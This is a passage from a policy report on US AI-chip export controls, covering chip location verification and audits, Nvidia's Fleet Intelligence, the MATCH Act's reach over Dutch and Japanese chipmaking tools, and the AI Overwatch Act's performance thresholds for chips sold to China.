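All of this depends on keeping the chip's key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could give a false location for the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes severe security problems in relying on a chip's built-in features, and warns that owners might have to replace insecure chips. Both papers are about treaties between governments,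 so they assume opponents with the resources of a state. A broker trying to resell 200 servers has fewer resources, but his customers in China may have as many as a state.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics, so the check does not depend on a stored key. Their method recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Telling apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model may be much harder.

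A small team demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100 using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). These examples suggest that the method can work in at least some conditions. But BIS would sometimes be checking chips whose owners want it to get the wrong answer, a problem Alphabet does not have when it tracks its own chips.

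Pings also cannot track a chip until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. This is a serious gap because smugglers often send chips on to China soon after the chips reach the first country. Commerce could narrow the gap by requiring buyers to bring their chips online by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery. Chips that had gone straight to China would then be missing when the deadline passed.

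Some honest owners' chips would also stop responding, because they had broken down. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a group of 100,000 would break down each year. With so few officers abroad, BIS could not visit a site every time a chip stopped responding. It would have to look for patterns, such as 80 chips at one site stopping on the same day.

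### What auditors can find

An auditor can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre (1%) are missing, and the auditor looks for 300 chosen at random. Each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance of finding all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor will therefore find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time.

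Small losses are much harder to find. If only 10 chips were missing, the same sample would reveal a gap about 26% of the time, and the auditor would have to check about 2,600 chips to reach 95%. How the auditor chooses the sample also matters, because servers usually hold eight GPUs and smugglers tend to take whole servers. Checking all eight chips in each of 38 servers would cover just over 300 chips, but would give the auditor only about a one in three chance of noticing that 1% of the servers were missing. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check chips in about 300 different servers.

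The calculation assumes the auditor has an accurate list of what should be at the site. BIS knows from licences and export filings how many chips have gone to a buyer over time, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector can't determine from this what the site should hold today. They suggest that BIS require inventory records. It already requires these, along with twice-yearly reports, from foreign data centres in its "validated end user" programme.

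It also assumes that the auditor can recognise a real chip. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how hard that can be, and one defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of everyone present, examining the labels for tampering and checking that the equipment runs. A better test would be to have the machine sign a challenge while the auditor watches, because a non-working copy can carry the right serial number but has no key to sign with.

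Even a perfect audit covers only the sites that inspectors know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Auditors of AI chips have one advantage, which is that they can establish that chips are missing without finding where they went.

### When to trust an operator

Engineers use "attestation" to mean a chip's signed reply to a server, but in the Chip Security Act it means a company's statement that it can account for its chips. Such a statement is much weaker evidence because it depends on the signers' honesty.

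Such a statement is most reliable when the company runs the chips itself, would lose a great deal if it lied, and expects someone to check. A large American cloud company meets these conditions fairly well. Selling a few servers illegally would be risky because it depends on buying many thousands more. IAPS cites American technology companies as an example of a group that spends little on evasion and badly wants to avoid discovery, and thinks basic security measures would be enough for them.

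A new company with no other business has much less to lose. But a company's size and reputation don't guarantee compliance, as the charges against Super Micro's co-founder suggest.

Commerce could make attestations more useful by requiring a senior manager to sign a list of serial numbers and by auditing a random sample of the lists. Investigators could disprove a false list more easily than a general assurance that "all chips are accounted for."

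### Which methods could work within a year?

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put into practice within about a year. They selected ten and grouped them by whether each verifies where chips are, who has acquired them, or what people are using them for.

| Method | What it verifies | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings to trusted servers | Location | High | Not invasive |
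| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
| Inspections by fixed video camera | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| Deeper checks on customers | User | Medium | Not invasive |
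| Audits of those customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud companies | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Not invasive |

Pings are the only method in the table rated as both highly effective and minimally intrusive. But Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement rather than tests, and their effectiveness rating for pings seems too high. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-resourced organisations linked to a state, and "medium" as open to evasion by a sophisticated actor. They also accept that a capable adversary could mislead a ping check, which fits "medium" better.

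Pings would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range matches the figures Transformer attributes to IAPS, which are 100 to 500 machines at $25,000 each. Brass and Aarne originally estimated less than $1 million in total to set up the system and run it for several years, because they expected to need only a few dozen servers at $2,000 to $6,500 a year. Even the highest figure is less than 3% of BIS's requested 2027 budget, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the chip companies to run the servers. Investigating the chips that fail the check could easily cost more than running it.

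The most unusual proposal is the random return request. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip in Shenzhen would be unlikely to reach Kuala Lumpur in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and BIS could lend a substitute while it examined the original.

This seems promising as a deterrent, but it would be an expensive way to measure how many chips are missing. To match the 300-chip audit described above, an embassy would have to receive, store and authenticate up to $8.5 million of hardware from a single data centre, at the server prices in the Thai case. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

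Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. In a directed tour, the auditor tells the staff which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code, so they cannot prepare everything beforehand. Inspectors have used fixed cameras for longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to watch nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors installed them at missile test stands in Iraq.

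None of the location methods can show whether a chip in an approved data centre is working for a Chinese customer. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power each cloud company supplies to each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer who rented 1,000 H200s for 30 days and achieved 40% of their peak speed would use about 10²⁴ operations, which is 1% of the threshold in the January 2025 rule on exporting models. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, the export regulations did not directly cover cloud access, so they treated this audit as a future measure. BIS's November rule on remote access makes it much more relevant. Because a customer can rent from several cloud companies, the companies would need to share information for the audits to work well.

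Avellar and Grunewald recommend running pings continuously and following up with video or visits when something looks wrong. They concede that most of their proposals involve some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner. The plan also needs people to do the checking, and the system they would like to use for accrediting private auditors does not yet exist.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The software estimates location from data about the server and communication delays, according to EconoTimes'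 *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Nvidia privately called chip tracking feasible, according to Bill Foster's account published in MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026. The company has not confirmed this. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

Earlier statements make Foster's account less surprising. A former particle physicist who has designed chips, he told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia had also acknowledged that a system for sending limited data, including a chip's location, would be technically feasible to develop. Foster's account adds that Nvidia thought it could meet the requirements of this particular bill.

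On 30 November, less than three weeks after the magazine published Foster's account, Nvidia announced that it would require GPU-rental cloud companies outside the United States, known as neoclouds, to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came days before Jensen Huang was due to testify in Congress about chips reaching China.

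According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is a far larger trial than the H100 demonstration, but only slightly more than the 88,000 or so chips that the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would have bought. Nvidia has not published how often the software gets a location wrong or fails to find one, which would help Commerce more than the number of chips covered.

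The requirement has two gaps. First, it applies only to neoclouds, so it would cover a company like Megaspeed but not a front company that claimed to want servers for its own use. Second, Voltgrid News cites a report that Nvidia supports signed replies only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the software offers much weaker proof for the H100 and H200, the chips in the Texas smuggling case. The second gap may be fixable, since the outside team's demonstration used an H100.

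### The dispute over back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned whether Nvidia's chips were secure, and Transformer reported that American proposals to track exports appeared to have fuelled their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily (2025)).

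Nvidia's reply is a good argument against kill switches, but location checks don't require a kill switch. A ping reveals roughly how far away a chip is, without exposing the data the chip is processing, and it cannot turn the chip off. Nvidia could also publish the code for customers to inspect, which would ease much of the suspicion about a hidden function.

People understandably confused location tracking with a kill switch. The plans Foster described to Reuters in May 2025 included rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act does not rule out a kill switch, so a foreign buyer might reasonably worry that a government able to locate the buyer's chips would later ask for the power to disable them.

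Location checks create some new risks. The software could contain mistakes, and the trusted servers become targets for attack. A data centre that keeps its machines off the public internet for security would have to allow at least one connection. These are ordinary engineering problems, and Nvidia has presumably judged them manageable, since it is about to make its own software compulsory for some customers. That will make it harder for its trade group to argue that the risks are unacceptable when the government asks for something similar.

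The privacy objection is weaker for the ping than for the records kept with it. A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing that a chip is within 100 km of Singapore. A register of every chip, its owner and its location would be commercially valuable, and Commerce would have to protect it. Fleet Intelligence also monitors performance, so a customer may want to know exactly which data goes to Nvidia and which goes to BIS. Brass and Aarne themselves ask what oversight would stop officials from misusing location data.

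In July 2025 trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for a full review of technical feasibility, and proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale", before Congress required tracking. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, called this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that a system works worldwide without deploying it. It also pointed out that chips already report their temperature and power consumption, so adding location would be a small change. The associations were right that a demonstration on a few chips does not show how a system will perform on a million, but that is a reason to begin with high-risk buyers and publish the results rather than wait.

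Loss of trust among foreign buyers is the hardest objection to answer, because even unfounded suspicion could do damage. China has an interest in encouraging that suspicion, since it could help Huawei. Nvidia shared the worry about buyers' trust in 2025, but has now decided to impose tracking on overseas neoclouds itself. How those companies respond will be better evidence of what buyers will tolerate than either side's predictions, although Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses.

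## What would the MATCH Act demand of the Netherlands and Japan?

The MATCH Act, short for the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, would give the Dutch and Japanese governments a deadline to restrict chipmaking machines as strictly as the United States does. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own law to their companies' machines. Chinese companies depend on Dutch, Japanese and American machines to make their own AI chips. Location checks can help keep Nvidia's chips out of China, but they don't affect this production. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April 2026, and the final text of the annual defence bill contains a softened version.

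### How the machines work, and who makes them

Chip factories print circuits with light. A lithography machine shines the light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses shrink the pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch material away or deposit more of it, and the factory repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

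line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers can reduce to 0.25 at best. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or billionths of a metre, and fill the gap between lens and wafer with water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can print lines down to about 36 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33, they can print lines down to about 10 nanometres wide.

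In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese factories are thought to run more than 300 of these machines. To print finer lines than one exposure allows, they expose the same layer several times and shift the pattern slightly each time. This method costs more and spoils more chips, but Huawei's Ascend AI chips depend on it.

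ASML dominates the market for immersion machines, and Nikon and Canon of Japan also make lithography equipment. Tokyo Electron competes with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research in etching and deposition.

The machines need almost constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate equipment and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The laser that produces the ultraviolet light also wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or Gigaphoton of Japan. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies may still do so, even for models they can no longer sell there.

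China is better prepared to replace some foreign chipmaking tools than others. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although Chinese toolmakers would struggle to replace whole fleets of foreign tools quickly. They are much further behind in lithography.

### From the first review to the 240-day deadline

The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated 20 April, which the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner of Washington state, offered to replace his original. He had introduced the original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April with shorter deadlines. The dates below assume the substitute becomes law on 1 January 2027.

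| Step | 2 April text | 20 April substitute | Date under the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials identify the key machines and factories | 60 days | 90 days | 1 April 2027 |
| Officials tell Congress how talks with allies are going | 90 days | 120 days | 1 May 2027 |
| Officials certify that allies have matched US controls, or the US extends its own | 150 days | 240 days | 29 August 2027 |
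| Last possible date if officials use the one delay | 240 days | 300 days | 28 October 2027 |
| The act expires | Five years | Five years | 1 January 2032 |

The head of BIS and the Secretary of State, in coordination with the Defense and Energy Departments, would first list "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no "country of concern" (such as China or Russia) makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Some items would go on the list automatically, including equipment that the United States or an allied supplier already licenses under a presumption of denial.

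They would also list key factories in China. These include plants that make advanced chips, restricted plants belonging to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and the premises of Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. Including the last group means the bill also aims to stop China's equipment makers from buying foreign parts.

Talks with the allies would start on the day the bill became law. American diplomats would ask them for a presumption of denial on sales of key equipment to anywhere in China, and on sales of practically any product containing American technology to the listed factories. They would also ask for a licence requirement for servicing.

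On day 240, officials would have to either certify that all the allied suppliers had done this or give Congress a list of those that had not. If Japan complied and the Netherlands refused, officials could not issue the certificate, and the United States would have to extend its controls to Dutch machines. The new US licence requirement for servicing would apply to equipment in the listed factories wherever it came from, so Japanese companies could need American permission too. Officials could then lift the controls for Japan, but the bill would not require them to.

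Officials could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt matching controls. If an ally complied but later relaxed its rules or approved too many licences, it would face American controls again within 60 days of an official finding.

The timetable appears to contain a drafting mistake. By day 180, officials would have to certify to Congress that sales of key equipment to China already need an American or allied licence. The allies' deadline for adopting those controls was originally day 150, but Baumgartner's substitute moved it to day 240 without moving the certification date. Officials would therefore have to certify that controls were in place when allies still had two months to adopt them.

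### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The substitute would cut the usual 25% de minimis threshold to zero, so any controlled American part would bring a foreign machine under US law. A single chip inside the machine would also do so if it was designed or made with American technology, and the bill requires officials to presume that it was. These rules would probably cover every modern lithography machine.

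Suppose a Chinese company orders a $60 million immersion machine from ASML in March 2027 for a factory that makes simple chips for cars. The machine contains an American light source. On 1 April, officials put this type of machine on their list because no Chinese company makes a comparable one in volume. The act does not stop ASML from delivering the machine over the summer, although the Dutch government may already require a licence.

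Suppose ASML is late shipping a $60 million machine and the Dutch government has refused to change its rules. On 29 August, US officials include the Netherlands in a list they send to Congress. BIS then sends ASML's chief executive an "is informed" letter explaining the new controls and the penalties. Under the ordinary 25% rule, the machine would come under US law only if it contained more than $15 million of controlled American parts, but under the new controls its light source alone is enough to bring it under US law. ASML applies to BIS for a licence and should expect a refusal. If it ships the machine without one, it risks a civil fine of up to $120 million, twice the value of the sale.

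If the Dutch government had matched the American controls in time, ASML would have applied to The Hague instead of Washington and should have expected the same refusal, losing the sale either way. The government's choice mostly determines whose officials refuse the application, which explains why it treats the bill as a question of sovereignty as well as trade.

If ASML had delivered the machine in July, the owner could keep using it, but once the controls took effect ASML would presumably need an American licence to repair it, calibrate it or update its software. If the machine were in one of SMIC's advanced factories, ASML also could not send spare parts.

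The bill would exempt any chip plant in China that already exists when it becomes law, as long as a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent outside the countries of concern owns and runs the plant. Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an could therefore keep receiving machines, subject to existing controls. A second Samsung factory built in 2028 would not qualify, and the Xi'an factory would lose its exemption if Samsung sold it to a Chinese buyer.

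Both April texts of the bill expire after five years, and a future administration could then relax the rules unless Congress had renewed the act. The controls would therefore be less permanent than ChinaTalk suggests when it describes the bill as carving them "into stone" and making them almost impossible to change.

### What the sponsors gave up in April

The most important concession is on servicing. The 2 April text required officials to refuse every application to service equipment in the listed factories, but the substitute requires only a licence. One reporting clause refers to reviewing servicing applications "under the same standard", which might mean a presumption of denial, but the operative clauses set no policy for deciding them. BIS could therefore approve every repair and still comply with most of the text. Since the case for the bill rests heavily on cutting off maintenance,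 the bill's effect would depend on BIS, which has recently relaxed some controls on China.

For sales, the substitute replaces the original bill's flat "policy of denial" with a presumption of denial, which allows exceptions. The original also named 15 Chinese companies as crucial to China's military and extended its restrictions to businesses that had a joint venture or research agreement with certain restricted companies. The substitute drops the list and the joint-venture provision. It no longer names Huawei, but it would still cover Huawei's factories if they make advanced chips.

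The sponsors also removed automatic coverage of several types of equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* highlights the removal of the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The first text also covered every immersion lithography machine, however accurately it aligned one exposure with the next. The substitute appears to keep much the same coverage by referring to an entry on the Commerce Control List and requiring officials to ignore one of its technical conditions.

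Neither text shows who asked for these changes. The White House and the industry had both raised concerns by the time of the markup, and some of the additions seem meant to help American toolmakers. One would bar officials from using the 60-day delay in a way that harmed US companies' technological lead over allied rivals. Under another, the act does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. Companies could also send information in confidence to the officials drawing up the lists.

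Dutch ministers were also lobbying. By late June they were in Washington for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That visit came too late to affect the committee's text, but there was still time to influence the defence bill.

The longer deadline would give Chinese companies more time to stock up on DUV machines. They previously bought $13 billion worth, spending about $500 million a month. At that pace, they could buy another $4 billion worth in 240 days, including about $1.5 billion worth in the 90 days that the substitute added.

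### Is the deadline 150 days or 240?

The 2 April text set a deadline of 150 days, and the 20 April substitute changed it to 240. ChinaTalk and IO+ both kept using the older figure after the committee voted. The two figures are easy to confuse because the original text allowed a 90-day delay, so its latest possible deadline was also day 240.

Even 240 may not be the figure the committee approved. Members amended the substitute at the markup before voting, according to the bill history in wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*. Negotiators on the defence bill could then have changed the deadline again.

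Shepardson and Freifeld mention no deadline in the final defence text, but they quote Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden. He said the MATCH provisions were softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. If he is right, the bill still does more than request talks. "Several" tools sounds narrower than the April texts, which covered every machine that met the chokepoint test. As quoted, McGuire does not say how strictly the final version treats servicing.

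### The case for binding the allies

Supporters argue that chipmaking machines are the weakest point in China's AI supply chain. Smugglers can hide servers, but very few companies can build an immersion lithography machine, and the machines stop working properly without maintenance by the maker's engineers. FDD Action (2026) calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point" and says that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

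Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips." That is an overstatement, since Chinese factories already own hundreds of the machines and would not stop production the day the act took effect. His claim is more defensible if he means that China could not easily add advanced capacity or replace machines that wear out.

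American toolmakers complain of unequal treatment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost servicing work in China's advanced factories when Washington tightened its rules, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept theirs. The United States had expected its allies to tighten their rules too. ChinaTalk says that servicing in China brings in as much as 25% of a company's income, but this cannot be right for ASML. The usual estimate of ASML's service revenue there is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 2% to 3% of its sales. The complaint is still fair, but American companies might not gain much from the bill, because it would also make BIS add any missing equipment to its own control list.

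John Moolenaar responded to the commercial objection by telling *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper, that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and push ASML out. On this view, ASML will lose its Chinese customers anyway, and selling them machines only makes that happen sooner.

### The Dutch and Japanese objections

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Critics of the bill say it puts up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk. JPMorgan analysts expect a smaller loss, estimating that the act would put ASML's revenue about 10% and its earnings per share about 12% below their earlier projections, according to *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by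 10%* (Pascoe, 2026). In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines.

These losses are serious, but ASML would survive them. Demand for AI chips has kept orders high for its best machines, which go to other countries.

The Dutch government's main argument is that the Netherlands "decides its own export control policy," as trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma put it (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). In June the government joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip supply chains, partly to show Congress that it could be trusted without a new law. In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In December Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington.

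The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on controls through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and suggested that it might slip to 2027. The defence text published on the day of that report included the proposal anyway.

The Netherlands has tolerated some American jurisdiction over chipmaking tools for years, which weakens the sovereignty objection to the act. ChinaTalk notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments have tacitly let the United States use its foreign direct product rule against the smuggling of banned tools through other countries. They would find it much harder to accept the rule for sales and repairs that their own laws allow.

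Dutch critics have a better argument when they point out that Congress is asking ASML to give up most of its business in China, while the United States has licensed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The sponsors can reply that many of them also oppose the H200 sales, and that chips wear out while a machine keeps making new ones for many years. But a Dutch minister has to deal with American policy as a whole, and may reasonably suspect that the next president who wants a trade deal with Beijing will exempt American companies.

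Japan's position differs from the Netherlands' because of what its companies sell. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines, but Tokyo Electron earns its money largely from etching and deposition equipment, where Chinese rivals are closest to catching up. A Chinese factory that lost its Tokyo Electron equipment might switch permanently to Chinese tools, whereas one that lost its ASML machine would have nothing comparable to buy. The Japanese government also has more to concede on servicing than on exports, because it still permits servicing in factories that make advanced chips.

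### Could the United States enforce it?

BIS could fine ASML or Tokyo Electron and, in the worst case, cut them off from American technology. A cutoff would be so severe that the United States could hardly use it. Without American parts, ASML could not build machines for anyone, including TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Punishing a sale to China this way would therefore shut down the United States' own supply of AI chips.

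The bill offers a more practical method. It lets officials control the essential components of a foreign machine when those components already come under US law, and it directs them to consider deep ultraviolet light sources especially. BIS could then stop Cymer, in California, from shipping a laser for a Chinese customer's machine without having to win a dispute with the Dutch government. Japan's Gigaphoton could supply a replacement laser, so the method would work much better with Japan's cooperation. ChinaTalk finds the bill vague about whether such suppliers could keep delivering and expects the administration to enforce only the minimum. The substitute version of the bill is fairly clear about the listed factories, since it would ban supplying them with any product under US jurisdiction, but the doubt about enforcement is justified.

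Controlling people is harder. Most of the engineers who service foreign machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, a chipmaker could hire them the following week, probably at a higher salary. The engineers would lose access to ASML's software updates and to specialists from the Netherlands, but they would still know how to calibrate the machines. ChinaTalk cites experts who think that China's advanced equipment would be inoperable within a year without foreign service, but expects the factories to keep running for longer.

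There is also a discouraging precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The cases differ because European leaders wanted the pipeline for energy security, while ASML's Chinese sales are mainly a commercial interest, and the allies have had years of talks about chip tools. But the MATCH Act could force ASML to choose which government to disobey, as the companies had to in 1982.

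Beijing could also punish ASML for obeying Washington. Under decrees issued in 2026, IO+ reports, the Chinese government can impose severe penalties on a foreign business that drops a contract because of another government's sanctions. In the example above, ASML would risk an American fine for delivering the car-chip machine and a Chinese one for cancelling it. Critics also expect Beijing to restrict exports of raw materials to the United States and Europe. ChinaTalk suggests that retaliation might be milder if Congress imposed the controls, because the President could tell Beijing that he had no choice. That seems optimistic, because the substitute leaves his officials so much discretion over licences.

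### Would it speed up China's own toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to risk its production on a domestic one. If it can't, it buys from a domestic toolmaker, which then gets the money and factory experience it needs to improve. Chinese companies might also take apart the scanners they already own and copy them.

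The effect would probably differ by type of machine. In etching and deposition, the act could give Chinese toolmakers a market they were already close to winning. The substitute partly allows for this, because officials would review the list every year and a machine would fail the chokepoint test once China made a comparable one in volume. But items that the bill lists automatically would stay controlled regardless, so allied companies could be barred from selling equipment that their customers could buy locally.

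In lithography, a faster Chinese effort would start from much further behind. The closest precedent is the 2019 decision on EUV, which gave China a strong incentive to build its own machine. Seven years later, its chipmakers still rely on imported DUV equipment. They responded to the decision by getting more out of this older technology, which the Dutch government still allowed China to buy. The MATCH Act would block new purchases and deny foreign components to the Chinese toolmakers trying to build a replacement.

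Owners of more than 300 machines could still try to keep them running by buying parts from unauthorised suppliers, trying lasers from the Chinese company RSLaser, or stripping some machines to repair others. Each of these would probably reduce output, and none would provide a new immersion machine. Whether the owners could keep operating until the act expired in January 2032 would depend a good deal on how many repairs BIS licensed.

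## What would the AI Overwatch Act do to chip sales to China?

The AI Overwatch Act would limit which finished chips American companies may sell to China. BIS would have to refuse every application to sell the most powerful ones, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. For less powerful ones, such as the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block each sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200.

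Brian Mast, the committee's chair, introduced the bill in December 2025. It would then have put any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20 under congressional oversight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Axios reported that the two parties agreed to add the outright ban on the strongest chips before the January vote. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill that would have banned H200 sales too. Roll Call reported that he said at the markup that he wished Mast's bill did the same, but that it would at least delay those sales.

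### Covered and restricted chips

Under the bill, "covered" chips need a licence and a congressional review, and China may not buy "restricted" chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes this structure in the January version. The limits below come from the U.S. House of Representatives text that Mast filed in June as an amendment to the defence bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, sets the same limits.

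The bill uses both total processing performance and performance density, which is the first figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip falls into a group if it meets any one of that group's tests.

| Test | Covered | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| Performance and density together | 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | 1,600 with a density of 21 |
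| Data speed, in gigabytes a second | 1,400 to memory, 1,100 to other chips, or 1,700 in total | No test |
| Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 | Same tests as above | 4,800, or 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 |

The H200 has a performance of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. It is covered but falls just short of both limits for restricted chips. The B200 exceeds both, with a performance of about 36,000 and a density of about 22.

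The density test would stop Nvidia from selling China a smaller Blackwell chip. The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together. A chip made from one of them would have a performance of about 18,000, under the limit, but its density would still be about 22, so BIS would have to refuse it.

The H20 shows why the bill also measures data speed. Its performance is about 2,370 and its density is 2.9, so it narrowly misses all the processing tests for covered chips. But it exchanges data with its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, nearly three times the limit. Khawam thought the memory test might capture the H20, and on these figures it would.

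Under the rule for new chips, BIS would have to refuse a 2027 Nvidia chip that matched the H200 exactly, although it could still license the H200 itself. As Nvidia retired its older models, the range it could sell to China would shrink. Khawam is mostly right to conclude that companies could not design future chips around the rules. But the rule for new chips has no data-speed test, so a new chip with the H20's figures would be covered but not restricted. Nvidia could still ask to sell it, and Congress would review the sale.

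The limits apply to sales to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the Secretary of State could add other countries under a US arms embargo. They also apply to sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS already requires a licence for such sales and confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt. The act would write that requirement into law, so a later change in the regulations could not remove it.

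### How long would the ban last?

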